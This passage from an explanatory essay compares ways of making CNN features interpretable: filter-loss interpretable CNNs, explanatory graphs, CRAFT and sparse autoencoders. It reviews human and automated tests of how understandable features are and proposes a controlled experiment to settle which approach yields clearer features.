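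| Interpretable CNN | retrained | all | 100 | 0.076 |
| Explainer | ordinary, unchanged | all | 100 | 0.049 |

The graph scores better than the interpretable CNN, but its score is an average over a small set of its best nodes, while the interpretable CNN's average includes its worst filters. The graph could score better even if its average node were less stable than the average interpretable filter, so the result doesn't necessarily contradict the claim.

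Using 20 images instead of 100 doesn't seem to give an advantage by itself. Ordinary VGG-16 filters had an instability of 0.140 in the graph's test and 0.137 in the filter loss's test, so the two procedures give nearly the same result when the ranking depends only on activation. We can't assume the same for the nodes, because their ranking also depends on position.

The networks also differ. The interpretable CNN has an extra layer, which accounts for much of its gain on birds, and a mask, whose effect the journal paper did not separate from that of the loss on this dataset. The graph is built from an ordinary VGG-16, which has neither. Even a fair ranking of the two figures would therefore compare the complete systems rather than the filter loss and mining alone.

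Zhang and colleagues' explainer gives the most useful comparison because it uses the filter loss but, like the graph, leaves the original network unchanged. The explainer's instability figure is lower than the graph's, even though it averages over all the filters and the graph's covers only the best nodes. Selecting filters and nodes in the same way would probably widen the gap. For this one network and dataset, the result favours the filter loss if steadiness is a good measure of meaning, though the mask may account for part of the difference.

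It is less clear that the explainer describes the network well. When Zhang and colleagues passed the explainer's reconstructed activations back to the bird classifier, the error rate rose from 1.09% to 6.04%. Some of the steadiness may also come from filters that respond to parts near the middle of the photograph. In one bird network, the team counted 58 filters for the head, 167 for the neck and 243 for the torso.

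The methods also seem to cover different parts of the animal. *Explanatory Graphs for CNNs* describes the graph's nodes as spread evenly over all the parts of an animal, while Zhang and colleagues describe the filters of an interpretable CNN as covering only a few distinctive parts. Both descriptions are based on heatmaps, without numbers. If they are right, the graph finds more of the parts than the filter loss does. For the tree, which has to divide a prediction among parts, a missing part could matter as much as an unsteady one. Shen and colleagues compared the interpretable CNN with another training method, but not with mining.

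### Asking people to predict a feature's response

Psychologists' methods test more directly whether a person would understand a feature, which neither steadiness nor overlap shows. Researchers show people examples of what activates the feature, then ask them to predict its response to new images. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2021) did this with feature maps from InceptionV1 in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*.

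Participants saw reference images that produced the strongest and weakest responses in a feature map, then chose which of two new photographs activated it strongly. They were right 92% of the time when the references were photographs and 82% of the time when they were synthetic images, generated to activate the feature as much as possible. Guessing would give 50%. With only one reference image, accuracy fell to 73% for photographs and 65% for synthetic images.

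These results suggest that people can learn what strongly activates many features of an ordinary network. But a mixed filter can also pass this test. If a filter responds most strongly to cats' heads and less strongly to their legs, the reference images and the correct answer may all show heads. Participants would then choose correctly without learning about the legs. Location instability has the same weakness.

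Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) used the same kind of task in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*. They collected more than 130,000 responses for 767 units in nine models, or about 170 per unit. They tested whether larger models or larger training sets lead to clearer units, and found no such effect. None of the newer models was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1), and some of the latest were harder.

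People did worse when Zimmermann and colleagues chose pairs of photographs with less extreme activations. A description based on the images that activate a unit most strongly therefore doesn't cover its weaker responses well, and these may include a filter's second meaning. Zimmermann and colleagues conclude that researchers need models designed to be interpretable, which is also the reasoning behind the filter loss. None of their nine models was trained with the filter loss, so their results support its aim but don't show whether it works.

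### Replacing the participants with a score

Human tests are too slow for comparing every feature of many networks. In *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023) developed an automated measure of interpretability based on the similarity between the images that activate a feature. They checked the measure against human judgements of single neurons, then used it to compare neurons with directions, and found directions in CNNs that scored higher.

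This is evidence that mining can find clearer features than a network's own filters. But Klindt and colleagues compared the directions with ordinary neurons, so their result doesn't show whether the directions are clearer than filters trained to represent one part. A measure of visual similarity may also be too strict for object parts. A cat's head looks very different from the front and from behind, yet a detector for both views has a simple meaning.

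In *Measuring Mechanistic Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (2024), Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel automated the prediction task. A program compares each new image with the reference images, using a model of how similar two images look to people, and predicts which new image will activate the unit more. The better its predictions, the higher the unit's score. The scores agreed well with existing human results, and a new experiment with people confirmed that units with high predicted scores were easier to interpret than units with low ones.

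Zimmermann and colleagues automatically scored the interpretability of more than 70 million units in 835 vision models. Models that classified images more accurately tended to have less interpretable units. The models differ in many other ways, so this correlation doesn't mean that making units clearer must reduce accuracy. The same score could easily be computed for interpretable CNNs, but like the original task, it would work less well for mixed filters.

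### Human tests of mined features

In the explanatory graph study, human raters found the mined nodes purer than ordinary filters. The filter loss lacks this kind of evidence, because Zhang and colleagues evaluated the interpretable CNN with metrics and with part names they assigned themselves.

Fel, Picard and colleagues also tested *CRAFT* with people. In one experiment, participants saw several crops from images of the same category and had to find the one that belonged to a different concept. They succeeded far more often than they would have by chance. In another, they compared crops for a concept with crops for one of its sub-concepts from an earlier layer, and chose the sub-concept's crops as more coherent about three quarters of the time. This supports the idea that a middle layer can separate meanings that the top layer has merged.

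A further experiment tested whether the explanations are useful. Participants studied a classifier's decisions together with an explanation, then predicted its decisions on new images. *CRAFT* improved their predictions significantly in two of three scenarios. The useful information could come from textures or backgrounds as well as parts, so success in this task doesn't require the kind of features that the filter loss produces. The task does measure whether knowing a network's features helps a person predict what the network will do, which the filter loss papers don't measure.

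In *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025) scored features by the similarity of the images that activate them, and compared the scores with people's choices in a large user study. Features from sparse autoencoders scored higher than CLIP's own neurons, and wider dictionaries and greater sparsity raised the scores. This study also compared mined features with an ordinary network.

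When Colin and colleagues corrected for chance, the order of two networks reversed. This is a reason not to compare percentages from different studies of this kind.

### Describing a network or replacing it

The methods differ in purpose, and even a perfect test would not change that. A mined feature helps describe an existing network, and the description can be wrong. If the network relies on a mixture of head, leg and fur, a description containing only features that each match a single part is misleading, however easily people understand it.

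A filter trained with the filter loss is part of the network, and its output feeds directly into the prediction. No separate interpretation step decides which activations belong to it, so it can't misrepresent the network as a poorly fitted node can, though its name can still be wrong. But the filter doesn't show how the network worked before training with the loss, when the network may have used different evidence to reach the same answers.

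The decision-tree paper combines the two purposes. Zhang and colleagues set out to explain the predictions of a pre-trained CNN, and their example is a patient who wants reasons for a recommended surgical plan. But their method retrains the network, so if a hospital already used the original, the tree would explain the retrained version instead. Mining would suit their aim better, even if its features were somewhat less clear, as long as they described the original network accurately.

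Someone who has to examine a network in use also needs the features to account for much of the network's behaviour. The explainer has to meet this requirement as well as produce clear features, so a comparison that scored only clarity would be incomplete.

### An experiment that would settle the claim

A fair test would start with one pre-trained VGG-16 and add the same extra layer to every version. Researchers would train four versions on the same images: an ordinary one, one with the mask, one with the filter loss and one with both. They would then apply the explanatory graph, the constellation model and the explainer to the ordinary version. They would need to repeat each training run with several random seeds, because some published differences are as small as 0.002.

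The methods produce very different numbers of features, from ten channels for the constellation model to tens of thousands of nodes for the graph. The researchers could compare the best ten features from every method and the best 500 from the graph and the filter-loss networks. They should choose these features on one set of images and measure them on another, so that lucky selections don't inflate the results. A random sample of each method's features would show what a typical one is like.

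All the methods should face the same test images, including ones in which a feature responds only moderately. If the graph may decline to place a node when its score is low, filters should have the same option, and the results should state how often each method uses it. The measurements would include:

- location instability, with a fixed central point as a baseline
- part interpretability before and after the mask
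- the share of all activation, and of the network's score, that the chosen features account for
- the number of different parts they cover

The test with people should check whether a feature responds to more than one thing. Participants could see a feature's strongest examples and then predict its response to photographs that show only a head, only a leg or neither. If they concluded from the examples that a filter detects heads, but it also fired on legs, they would make mistakes that the usual task would miss. They could also click where they expect the response, as in Colin and colleagues' study, which would distinguish a detector for one part from a detector for the whole animal. Participants shouldn't know which method produced a feature.

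The test would need about 680 independent answers per method to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 85% and 90% correct answers at the usual 5% significance level. Answers about the same feature aren't independent, so it would be better to test hundreds of features with a few answers each than a handful of features with many answers each.

The strongest form of the claim would hold if filters trained with the loss were clearer than the mined features both in the random samples and among the best of each kind. If they were clearer only in the random samples, mining could reach the same clarity by discarding its poor features, but it would then describe less of the network. If the network with only the mask did equally well, the improvement would be due to the mask.
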